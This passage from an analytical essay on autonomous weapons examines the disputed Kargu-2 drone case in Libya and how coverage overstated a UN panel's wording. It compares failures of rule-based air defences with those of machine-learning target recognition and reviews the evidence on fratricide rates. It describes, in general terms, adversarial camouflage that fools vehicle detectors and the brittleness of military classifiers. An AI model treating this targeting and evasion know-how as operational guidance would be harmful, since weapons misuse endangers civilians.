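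"Without requiring" is also ambiguous. A drone that can attack without a radio link may still have one, and its operator may have picked the target before the link dropped. "Find" suggests the drone searched for the target itself, and "programmed" suggests someone had set it up to do so. But the panel never wrote that a particular Kargu-2 had used this capability.

### Presence, attack, selection and death

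There is good evidence that the drone was in Libya. The panel listed it among the weapons Turkey had supplied in breach of the embargo, and gave 27 May 2020 as the date it was identified. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* also mentions Kargu-2 remnants found there.

The evidence that the Kargu-2 attacked anyone is weaker. The panel gave no date, place or target for any Kargu-2 strike. It cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published analyses, its own analysis and social media for its whole account of how the war had shifted, but didn't show which of these supported the sentence about the drones. The AI Incident Database dates the event to 27 March 2020, but that is only the day the Tripoli government announced its offensive.

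The main text's only support for the claim that the drone selected its own target is the remark about programming. The panel did not reach Libya until late November 2020, Turkey gave it little or no information about arms supplies, and Haftar's side had stopped answering its letters. The French analyst Olivier Dujardin points out in Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* that to know the drone had no radio link, a witness would have needed equipment to detect its signals and knowledge of which frequencies it used.

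The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Live Science and The Verge (in an article that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*) were among the readers who inferred deaths from the phrase "significant casualties". But the phrase comes straight after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so it most naturally means that the drones had destroyed many of those. People may well have died, since exploding drones were attacking convoys. Attributing a death to one weapon is harder, because the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, as Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, noted.

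### What Turkey and STM answered

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said that an attack depends on "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* presented this as a denial that the drone could attack autonomously at all. İsmail Demir, then Turkey's head of defence procurement, conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field this capability, but insisted that a person always gives the final order.

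Both men had reasons to deny the story, because it involved a banned arms delivery and a product for export. STM's advertising made the story easier to believe. Its brochure said the drone carried machine-learning software that could respond to targets such as a "vehicle, person etc." In a 2025 press release, STM called a newer version "fully autonomous" but described a test in which the drone dived "under operator control".

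These statements are compatible if STM uses "autonomous" for a drone that flies and homes in on a target by itself once a person has chosen it. Dujardin thinks the Kargu-2 works this way, judging from promotional videos. The operator picks a person or vehicle on a tablet and orders the attack, and the drone follows the target and dives without further steering. The radio link stays open so the operator can cancel the attack. Used like this, the Kargu-2 would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target.

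Neither the advertising nor the denials should count for much. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, considers a contractor's boasts about artificial intelligence roughly as credible as a bad actor's promise that people are always in control.

### How the story grew

The report appeared in March 2021, but most coverage came at the end of May, after researcher Zachary Kallenborn and journalist David Hambling had written about it. Both were cautious. In his headline, preserved in the AI Incident Database, Kallenborn asked whether a "flying killer robot" had been used in Libya and answered "Quite possibly". Hambling wrote in New Scientist that drones "may have attacked" people autonomously.

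News coverage soon became less cautious. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "If confirmed". Military Africa (2021) reported that the drone had "hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers", a detail absent from the panel's passage. Two American public radio stations ran the same article, which noted that the UN report did not explicitly say anyone had died. Connecticut Public's headline (2021) referred to a first killing, while WRVO's (2021) did not mention one.

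Some writers also altered the panel's words. CNET, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, quoted the main sentence without its mention of remotely piloted drones and did not mark the cut. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* cut the same words but marked the gap with an ellipsis. Both versions lose the "or", so the autonomous weapons seem to have made all the attacks. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* put "autonomous mode" in quotation marks, though the phrase does not occur in the passage.

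In *The U.S. says humans will always be in control of AI weapons*, published in The Washington Post in July, De Vynck (2021) asked readers to picture dozens of small drones choosing targets and diving on trucks and soldiers, and called this "a real scene". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, listed the Libya incident among the first documented cases of weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control, but it gave the wrong year for the incident.

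### Careful and careless readings

Some ban advocates took more care. Stop Killer Robots did not claim that anyone had died, and it could fairly point out that a UN report had mentioned such weapons in use. But it was wrong to write that the report had "revealed" their use, which implied that the panel had proved it. Kallenborn stayed careful as the story spread, saying in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, only that it could. Even the claim that it could relies heavily on STM's description of its product.

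The UNIDIR commentary is rightly cautious at first, calling it "impossible to say" whether the drones had operated autonomously. Later it asserts that they would have failed "constantly" in such a complex setting. That is a guess about this type of technology, and nobody has reported a failure from Libya.

Sceptics also overstated their case. Dujardin was right about the missing evidence, but he wrongly said that the UN had reported a killing on 27 March. He also wrote that the technology for such an attack did not yet exist, because a small drone could not reliably recognise faces in a complicated scene. But he accepts that drones could recognise people and vehicles, and a commander who wants every truck on a road destroyed does not need a drone that recognises faces. A drone that attacked the first truck it detected would still be an autonomous weapon, though a crude one.

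The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, who opposes a comprehensive ban, considers the argument about a first killing misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asks instead whether anyone could have used the drone lawfully. He thinks a commander could largely avoid endangering civilians by sending it only where there were none. Retreating soldiers are a harder case because the law protects any who are wounded or trying to surrender. He argues that knowingly using a drone that cannot spare such people could amount to an illegal order to take no prisoners. This objection would hold whether or not the Kargu-2 in Libya was the first of its kind to kill.

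### Incidents and accidents

In this debate an incident is any event that somebody thinks worth recording, whether or not anything went wrong. An accident is an event that causes unintended harm. Aviation investigators instead use "incident" for the less serious events. The Patriot fratricides and the destruction of the Iranian airliner were accidents as well as incidents, because the crews did not mean to attack friendly aircraft or civilians.

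Databases can blur the difference between weapons that failed and weapons that worked. OECD's *Turkey's STM KARGU AI Drone Secures First Armor-Piercing Export Deal* (2025) is an entry in a monitor of AI "incidents and hazards", but it records a successful weapons test and a sale, so it would be wrong to count such entries as failures.

Suppose the strongest version of the Libyan story is true, and a Kargu-2 found a retreating truck by itself and killed the driver. The commander who launched it wanted retreating trucks destroyed, so the weapon worked as intended. Hitting a farmer's truck or one from its own side would have been an accident, but no one has reported that. The case is therefore evidence about the use and spread of autonomous weapons, and does not show a malfunction. It supports the objection to any machine choosing whom to kill, but gives much less support to the argument that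 autonomous weapons cause accidents.

### What the case supports

The Kargu-2 case shows that companies openly sell drones of this kind. According to *Deadly drones act alone*, the Turkish military bought at least 500 of them, and the OECD entry reports export contracts covering more than ten countries on three continents. The case also shows that such a drone reached Libya's civil war despite an embargo. UNIDIR expects that groups willing to take risks will be the first to use unreliable autonomous weapons, and Libya fits that prediction if the drones really selected their targets.

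The best-supported lesson is that outsiders can hardly tell when a weapon acts alone. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Governments and manufacturers are also often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat, as *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes. Ban advocates can argue that this is a reason to agree on rules before the weapons spread further. Opponents can reply that a treaty would be hard to enforce if inspectors cannot recognise a violation, and UNIDIR accepts that this is a problem for any rule based on autonomy.

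The case cannot provide a failure rate because there are no public figures for how many Kargu-2s the Tripoli forces launched or how many hit the wrong target. It also cannot show that the drone was unpredictable, because nobody knows what its operators expected it to do.

### What would settle it

Different evidence would be needed for each claim:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Remaining difficulty |
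|---|---|---|
| The drone was in Libya | Wreckage with a serial number, photographed at a known place | Proves delivery, not use |
| It attacked | Wreckage at a strike site, or video from the drone | Other weapons were hitting the same convoys |
| It selected the target | A mission log with no operator command choosing the target | The log may have burned, and its owner could withhold or alter it |
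| It killed someone | Medical records, and fragments that match its warhead | Records from a retreat are likely to be poor |

The most important evidence is the log, which would need to show what area and type of target someone had entered before launch, when the drone locked on, and whether an operator had chosen or confirmed the target before then. A record of the radio link alone would not be enough, because the link could have failed in the last seconds of an attack that a person had ordered, or stayed open while an operator only watched.

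Without a log, the best witnesses would be the people who launched the drones. The soldiers under attack could describe the explosion but not whether a person or the drone had selected them as targets. A recovered drone's software might show what the drone could do, though UNIDIR warns that even taking a weapon apart does not always give a clear answer.

### Better-documented examples

The panel's list also records an Israeli Harpy reaching the Tripoli forces in April 2020, seven weeks before the Kargu-2 entry. The Harpy is a less ambiguous case because it searches for radars by itself, so if anyone launched it, there is little doubt that it selected its own target. It attracted far less attention, perhaps because it dates from the 1980s and attacks equipment. Whether a Kargu-2 attack would have been the "first" depends on whether the Harpy counts.

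Other recent examples leave unclear whether a machine chose the target. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions a computer module that lets the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, track targets autonomously, and "AI-guided" swarm attacks by Israel in Gaza. A person may choose the target before the Lancet starts tracking it, and "AI-guided" could describe attacks on targets chosen by either people or software.

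The most direct account is in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), where a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, these were quadcopters that flew towards the front line, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they searched for and attacked targets without supervision. Smith calls it the clearest public account so far, "if accurate".

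This account is better evidence than the Libyan passage because its source comes from the side that used the drones and described how they chose their targets. But a source in the arms industry may also want to advertise what its products can do, and a log or video would be more convincing than his word. The test is no better than the Libyan passage as evidence of malfunction, because drones told to destroy anything in an area are following their instructions whether they kill soldiers or a civilian there.

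## Do failures of rule-based weapons predict failures of machine learning?

People who cite the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 as warnings about machine learning in weapons are arguing from analogy. Aegis and Patriot, the systems involved, were rule-based, meaning that their software followed instructions people had written explicitly. Many of the weapons now in dispute use machine learning, in which engineers fit the software's behaviour to data. To build a target recogniser, for example, they give a neural network thousands of labelled images of vehicles and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, without writing a description of what a tank looks like.

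### What the analogy needs

An argument from the Patriot fratricides to a drone with learned target recognition has four premises:

1. Patriot had a certain feature, such as a crew with one minute to check the computer.
2. That feature helped to cause a shootdown.
3. The drone has the same feature.
4. Nothing else about the drone stops the feature from doing the same harm.

If all four are true, the drone may fail in the same way, though the argument does not show how often. One shared cause of failure is stronger evidence than a long list of similarities, which adds little because most of what two weapons have in common never caused an accident.

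The argument also depends on an accurate account of the old case. The Aegis system on the Vincennes could not identify types of aircraft, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that it had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. They cite the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's advice. The crew did ignore good data, but that is a different mistake from overruling a correct classification, so the case is a poor guide to how people treat a machine that does classify.

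In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton uses the Tornado shootdown to argue about the risks of machine learning. Atherton warns that armed forces will struggle to collect accurate training data, and quotes a UN researcher's view that the battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build a system. Patriot had no training data, so the Tornado case cannot support that claim directly. More generally, though, both kinds of system can meet conditions that they were not prepared for. The Army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks and then used it under a sky full of friendly aircraft.

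### Causes that carry over

Some causes of the old accidents, most clearly time pressure, have little to do with how the software works. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, the Maven Smart System, American targeting software that uses machine learning, gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. They also report that an Army corps using Maven with twenty people had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Cutting staff that much probably also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

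Poor supervision would also carry over to machine learning, because replacing a weapon's rules with a neural network would not change how an army trains its crews. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience it has often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. He also thinks drills made Patriot's operators brittle in the same sense as its software, since neither could cope with a situation that had not been planned for.

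In the worst recent case, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who described flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The article appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its findings, so AI's role remains unclear.

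If the reported findings are right, the Minab strike looks more like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when planners relied on faulty maps, than like a failure of image recognition. A better neural network would not have helped if its information was out of date. A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

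Machine learning also does not remove the old problem of ambiguous identity. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a network could recognise every T-72 and still fail to distinguish Russian ones from Ukrainian ones.

Ambiguity can also defeat a safeguard that depends on how the software classifies a target. According to Brookings, the US Army's manual now lets Patriot crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce fratricide, but crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so this rule would not have protected it. Similarly, a rule requiring human approval for attacks on people but not on vehicles would fail whenever a network mistook a group of people for a vehicle.

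Procurement carries over for a simple reason that *Machine Failing* points out: AI weapons are still software that armed forces have to buy.

### Brittle rules become errors on unfamiliar data

Patriot's software was brittle because engineers had written a profile of an anti-radiation missile that also fitted some aircraft. A learned recogniser has no written profile and is instead vulnerable to data unlike its training examples, where it may rely on clues that worked only in the training images.

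*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) shows how this happens. Shaya trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on about 78,000 images from a factory, a town and woodland. Shaya also trained some networks on images with the vehicle blanked out, and others on images showing only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings. Guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

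| Part of the image provided | Accuracy in the training settings | Accuracy in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the training settings, a network could identify the vehicle from the background alone three times out of four, because particular vehicles had stood on particular patches of ground. In new settings the background was misleading, and removing it raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

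The background explains only a small part of the failure, though. Even the networks trained on the vehicle alone fell from about 95 per cent to 31 per cent. Part of the reason may be that the same vehicle produces a different radar image under different conditions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, describes such images as highly sensitive to changes in sensor, resolution and viewing angle.

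Shaya measured the effect of angle separately. Networks trained on images from a single downward angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and to 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. A drone that flew much lower than the aircraft that collected its training data could lose accuracy for this reason even over familiar ground.

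Some objects will be missing from the training data, or missing from the angle at which the weapon views them. When Shaya's networks were trained without images of a few vehicles at the test angle, but with such images of the others, accuracy on those few fell to 9 per cent. The networks misidentified most images of the few as vehicles that did have training images at that angle. A weapon could similarly match an unusual farm vehicle to the closest entry on a list of military targets. The Patriot software made a comparable mistake when it classified a Tornado as a missile.

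Image detectors can have similar trouble. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. Its score for finding each vehicle and naming its type was 86.6 out of 100 on new photographs without camouflage, but 56.8 on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, nets or special coverings. Most of those vehicles were still plainly visible, and the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

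In another test, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) applied one classifier to 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. The researchers attribute the difference to video quality. Three videos are too few to establish a typical error rate, but the results show how an average could hide conditions in which the classifier is wrong more often than right.

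A better network design may not be enough to keep accuracy from falling in a new setting. In *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, Silva, Remer and colleagues (2026) compared four designs on civilian surveillance images and found that a change of setting affected accuracy more than the choice of design.

These experiments are recent, but they tested fairly small or specialised networks. None used the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 to recognise targets, so their error rates should not be generalised to all machine learning. Older findings need even more caution. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reported that AI was brittle and worse than people at recognising objects in complex scenes, but it reviewed 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023, so its findings describe the technology of those years.

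### Readable rules become opaque weights

After the Tornado's loss, the RAF board found that Patriot's missile profile was too broad. An engineer could find the limits on speed and flight path in the software and tighten them. A neural network that mistook a bus for a missile launcher would have no comparable line of code to correct, because its decision would depend on the combined effect of millions of numbers.

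A standard method for finding faults before an accident, failure modes and effects analysis, lists the ways each part of a system could fail and traces the consequences. Alblas and colleagues explain that the method suits rule-based systems because their behaviour is explicit. But nobody can work through every image a camera might send to a neural network, so engineers have to judge the network from a limited set of tests.

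Opacity is a matter of degree. Shaya found the background shortcut by covering parts of the images, without examining the model's weights. Alblas and colleagues tried to speed up such investigations by having other AI models sort test images into groups and describe each group in words. An engineer might then learn, for example, that a classifier fails on vehicles in snow. On military images, the method grouped pictures by their surroundings, but the descriptions of the groups overlapped, and the results were not yet good enough to automate the checks.

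Readable rules are also less useful than they seem if nobody corrects known faults. Patriot's missile profile was readable, but the Army went to war in 2003 without correcting a fault that its own tests had found.

### Manipulated inputs

Armies have long tried to deceive their enemies, and an opponent who knew the profile Patriot used to identify missiles could have tried to exploit it. If a weapon recognizes targets with a neural network, an enemy can design a pattern that misleads the network but hides nothing from a person. The software might fail to detect a truck painted with such a pattern, even though a soldier would still see the truck.

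*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests of such patterns on vehicle detectors, in several kinds of simulated weather and in a real setting. The patterns were far from reliable, because glare, darkness, fog and rain all interfered with them and their effect varied between types of detector. The threat is therefore less alarming than a demonstration in good light might suggest, but an enemy can choose when to use a pattern and can keep trying new ones.

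None of the four incidents is a precedent for an adversary deliberately deceiving a system. Nobody was trying to make the Vincennes crew mistake an airliner for a fighter, and the Tornado's crew was flying back to base. An argument based on those accidents would therefore leave out this danger entirely. The number of errors in ordinary tests is also a poor guide to the danger, because an adversary's deception does not happen by chance.

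### One model in many weapons

Rule-based weapons can also repeat a mistake across a fleet, since every Patriot battery could share the same software fault. Machine learning can spread a mistake further, because engineers often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on general data, and adapt it to their own task. Weapons from different manufacturers could then inherit the same weakness.

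Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images. On a standard test with ten types of military vehicle, it scored 99.1 per cent, the same as a network first trained on ordinary photographs. When the vehicle was removed from the image, SARATR-X still scored 79.2 per cent and the other network 73.3, so SARATR-X was relying more on the background. The difference appeared in all three training runs. Two manufacturers who adapted SARATR-X separately could easily both end up with systems that rely on the background in this way, and neither could tell from the usual test score.

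A shared shortcut could be harmless for years and then cause errors in many weapons at once, for instance when a fleet moved from desert to farmland. The harm would depend on how much damage the weapons could do and whether anyone could stop them.

Using several different networks might reduce the risk if they failed on different images. The uneven results with adversarial camouflage suggest that they sometimes do, but Silva's four designs all had trouble with a change of setting. Copying also lets a correction reach every weapon as quickly as the fault did.

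### How people treat AI advice

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the computer's answer. The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues provides some of the first experimental evidence on whether future officers would accept an AI's answer too.

In one study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Each cadet then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

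In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the study estimated that the cadets would make this error 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

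The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is about the same as guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it. Training in AI is another possible explanation, but the study did not test it separately.

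The study also found that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure is misleading at face value. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes many people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that sticking to an answer can reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

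The most useful result for the comparison with Patriot is that cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). In this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though paying attention to testing is sensible. Cadets who trust a system because their superiors call it well tested are depending on their superiors to be correct, as Patriot's crews did in 2003.

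A survey cannot reproduce the fear of an incoming missile, and the cadets took part for a little course credit. The results on training are encouraging, but they do not show what a tired crew would do after a network had been right a thousand times in a row. Earlier research cited in the study found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Could the old failures be misleading?

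Accidents with rule-based weapons may understate the risk of machine learning. Investigators could trace Patriot's mistake to a profile that any engineer could understand, and a crew could in principle have learned that a descending aircraft with a dead transponder might look like a missile. It is much harder to teach a crew when to doubt a network whose errors depend on the texture of the ground. In Shaya's main test, the network was almost 97 per cent accurate until the scenery changed, so its earlier results gave no warning of the failure.

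Failures of rule-based weapons may also make machine learning look riskier than it is, because learned systems can handle some of the ambiguous cases that the old rules got wrong. Patriot compared a flight path with a fixed profile. A network could combine the path with the aircraft's speed, radar reflection and route, and classify it as probably a friendly jet with a broken transponder. It could do this only if its training data included enough such jets, real or simulated.

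There is good evidence that learned recognition can become more robust. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested models on 18 types of military vehicle as they covered more of each picture with simulated rain, snow and other obstructions. Within one family of models, the smallest correctly identified the vehicle in 70.5 per cent of clear pictures and the largest in 88.5 per cent. Averaged over all levels of obstruction, the smallest kept 56 per cent of its original accuracy and the largest 77 per cent. Each test ran only once, but the improvement is large.

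Their results on retraining are less straightforward. Adapting the final layer of one model to military vehicles raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent, but the share of that accuracy it kept in snow fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying the figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before the change and 32 per cent after it, so retraining made the model much better in good conditions and no worse in snow. Anyone who tested the retrained model only on clear pictures would have expected too much of it in snow.

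Engineers can also repair a known weakness. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs. This raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the drop that camouflage had caused, without lowering its score on ordinary vehicles. Even laying black bars across the training photographs raised the score to 62.6. The artificial camouflage helped with branches and nets, which the editing model could imitate, but not with the special coverings, which it drew badly.

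Both objections can therefore be right, but about different situations. Learned systems probably handle ambiguity better than rule-based systems did when conditions resemble those in their training data. In other conditions, they may fail in ways that are harder to foresee.

### "That old stuff doesn't apply"

Hawley complained that people dismiss experience like his because "that old stuff doesn't apply", but he was guessing at their reasons. He introduced the line with "Perhaps the idea is" and quoted nobody. A fair test of his complaint needs a stronger argument for the opposing view.

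Such an opponent could say that Hawley describes a passing stage of the technology, because his warnings about brittleness were based on software that could not learn. Engineers can now retrain a network on each failure and on thousands of simulated variations of it. The opponent could add that as the network improves, operators have fewer mistakes to catch, so it matters less that people are bad at catching them.

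The reply is strong on software, and the tests by van Woerden's and Stein's teams support it. But Hawley writes that the technology may be the easiest part to fix. He worries most about the "dangerous middle ground", a phrase he borrows from earlier work on automation. In this middle ground, a machine works well enough that its operators lose practice and stop paying close attention, but it still needs them to step in at critical moments. Improving the machine can make this worse until it needs no help at all.

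We lack evidence that AI targeting has passed that point in real operations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The title of the companion article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), describes only timing, and deaths could have risen for other reasons, such as more strikes or looser rules. The investigation is a reason to doubt claims of early success, but it provides little evidence about what current software can do, because the early Maven was a much weaker system than today's.

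Armed forces could test this disagreement. They could run a weapon in unfamiliar terrain, against deception and with broken transponders, with and without an operator able to intervene, and compare the mistaken attacks. They would also have to record every error the operators had a chance to catch, because operators who caught nothing might have had no errors to catch or might not really have been checking.

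## Comparing machine incidents with human error rates

Calculating a failure rate from a list of accidents requires knowing the number of occasions on which an accident could have happened. For an air-defence battery, several reasonable ways of counting those occasions give very different results. Comparing the battery's rate with human error also requires a human rate that counts occasions in the same way.

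### Two fratricides out of how many?

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) put Patriot's fratricide rate in the 2003 war at 18 per cent, because two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units destroyed friendly aircraft. In 2017 he wrote, less precisely, that two of "11 ballistic missile engagements" were fratricides. That cannot be right, since Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The 2007 breakdown fits the other evidence: nine engagements were against real ballistic missiles, one was against the Tornado, and one was against the F-18, which Patriot units had reported as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board and the U.S. Army also counted nine real missiles.

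Eleven engagements are too few to establish how often Patriot hits friendly aircraft when it fires. Even if the engagements were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not really independent, because they took place within a few weeks and the crews shared the same training.

The 18 per cent also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 per cent if Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and 100 per cent if Iraq had fired none, even though Patriot's ability to recognise aircraft would have been the same. Including the 1991 war would also lower the figure, because Patriot crews engaged Scuds then without destroying a friendly aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for Congress, found no aircraft losses to American or allied fire in that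 war.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 2003. The two losses to Patriot batteries amount to one per 20,500 sorties, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly one in 5,700 to one in 170,000. Many of those flights probably never came within range of a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher.

A third method is to count each time a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board put the number of these occasions in the millions. If each of about 60 batteries had seen every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million occasions, or one fratricide for every 1.2 million. But no battery could have seen every flight, and nobody has published the real number of occasions. The number of batteries is also uncertain, since the board counted up to 62 and the Army 54.

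| Denominator | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | When Patriot fired, how likely was the target to be friendly? |
| 41,000 sorties | 1 in 20,500 | How likely was a coalition flight to end in a Patriot shootdown? |
| Up to 2.5 million observations | 1 in 1.2 million, if every battery saw every flight | How often did a battery shoot down a friendly aircraft it could see? |
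| 9 ballistic missiles engaged | 2 aircraft lost for 9 missiles | What did the protection cost in friendly aircraft? |

A ban advocate who cites 18 per cent and a defender of Patriot who cites one in 20,500 are describing the same two accidents. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the launches. The 18 per cent is more useful to an officer whose display is recommending a launch, and the figure per sortie to a pilot. Observations are the best of these denominators for a comparison with people, because they include all the times a battery correctly held its fire.

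### How often soldiers kill their own side

Military writers long put friendly fire at about 2 per cent of casualties. In *Friendly Fire*, Sa'adah (1992), an Army doctor, went back to the few detailed casualty surveys, found rates at least five times as high, and called such reassuring numbers "nonsense". The Office of Technology Assessment used the same surveys. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) give British and American figures for the invasion of Iraq.

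| War | Share of deaths caused by own side | How researchers got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 13% | A battalion doctor recorded the cause of every wound and interviewed the wounded |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 15%, or 24% of the autopsied dead | Surveys of casualties, with autopsies on some of the dead |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | At least 10% | Counted deaths from four types of weapon that the enemy almost certainly lacked |
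| Gulf War, 1991 (US) | 24% | Official investigations; 35 of 148 battle deaths |
| Iraq, 2003 (US) | 14% | Official records; 19 of 139 deaths from all causes |
| Iraq, 2003 (UK) | 18% | Official records; 6 of 33 deaths from all causes |

The evidence against the 2 per cent figure is strong, but the higher figures are not a general human error rate. The Second World War surveys covered a few units in jungle fighting. The Vietnam figure is a minimum because it leaves out deaths from all other types of American weapons. Some of the apparent rise in 1991 came from better detection. Only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a traceable residue, so investigators could prove mistakes that earlier armies might never have noticed.

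The friendly-fire share also depends on the denominator. The 1991 figure is a share of battle deaths, while the 2003 figures include accidents, which caused more than half of the British deaths. Counting only deaths from enemy or friendly fire raises the British share for 2003 from 18 to 43 per cent and the American share from 14 to 17. The share also rises when the enemy kills few people, just as Patriot's rate rises when the enemy fires few missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions an alternative that compares the 35 Americans killed by their own side in 1991 with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, a ratio of well under 1 per cent.

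Patriot's 18 per cent is a share of engagements, while the 24 per cent for 1991 is a share of deaths, so comparing them does not show that Patriot was safer than soldiers. The 2003 figures would not be a purely human baseline either, because they include people whom Patriot killed, such as the Tornado's crew, who account for two of the six British friendly-fire deaths.

Data from the US Army's National Training Center in California come closer to a usable human error rate. Soldiers there fight mock battles with lasers attached to their guns, and sensors record the hits. The Office of Technology Assessment summarises a RAND study of 83 of these battles, each involving roughly a battalion. At least 1 per cent of the visiting units' vehicle losses came from their own side's direct fire. Artillery hit friendly forces in 3.6 per cent of its missions. Only about a third of the missions hit anything,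 so roughly a tenth of those hit friendly forces.

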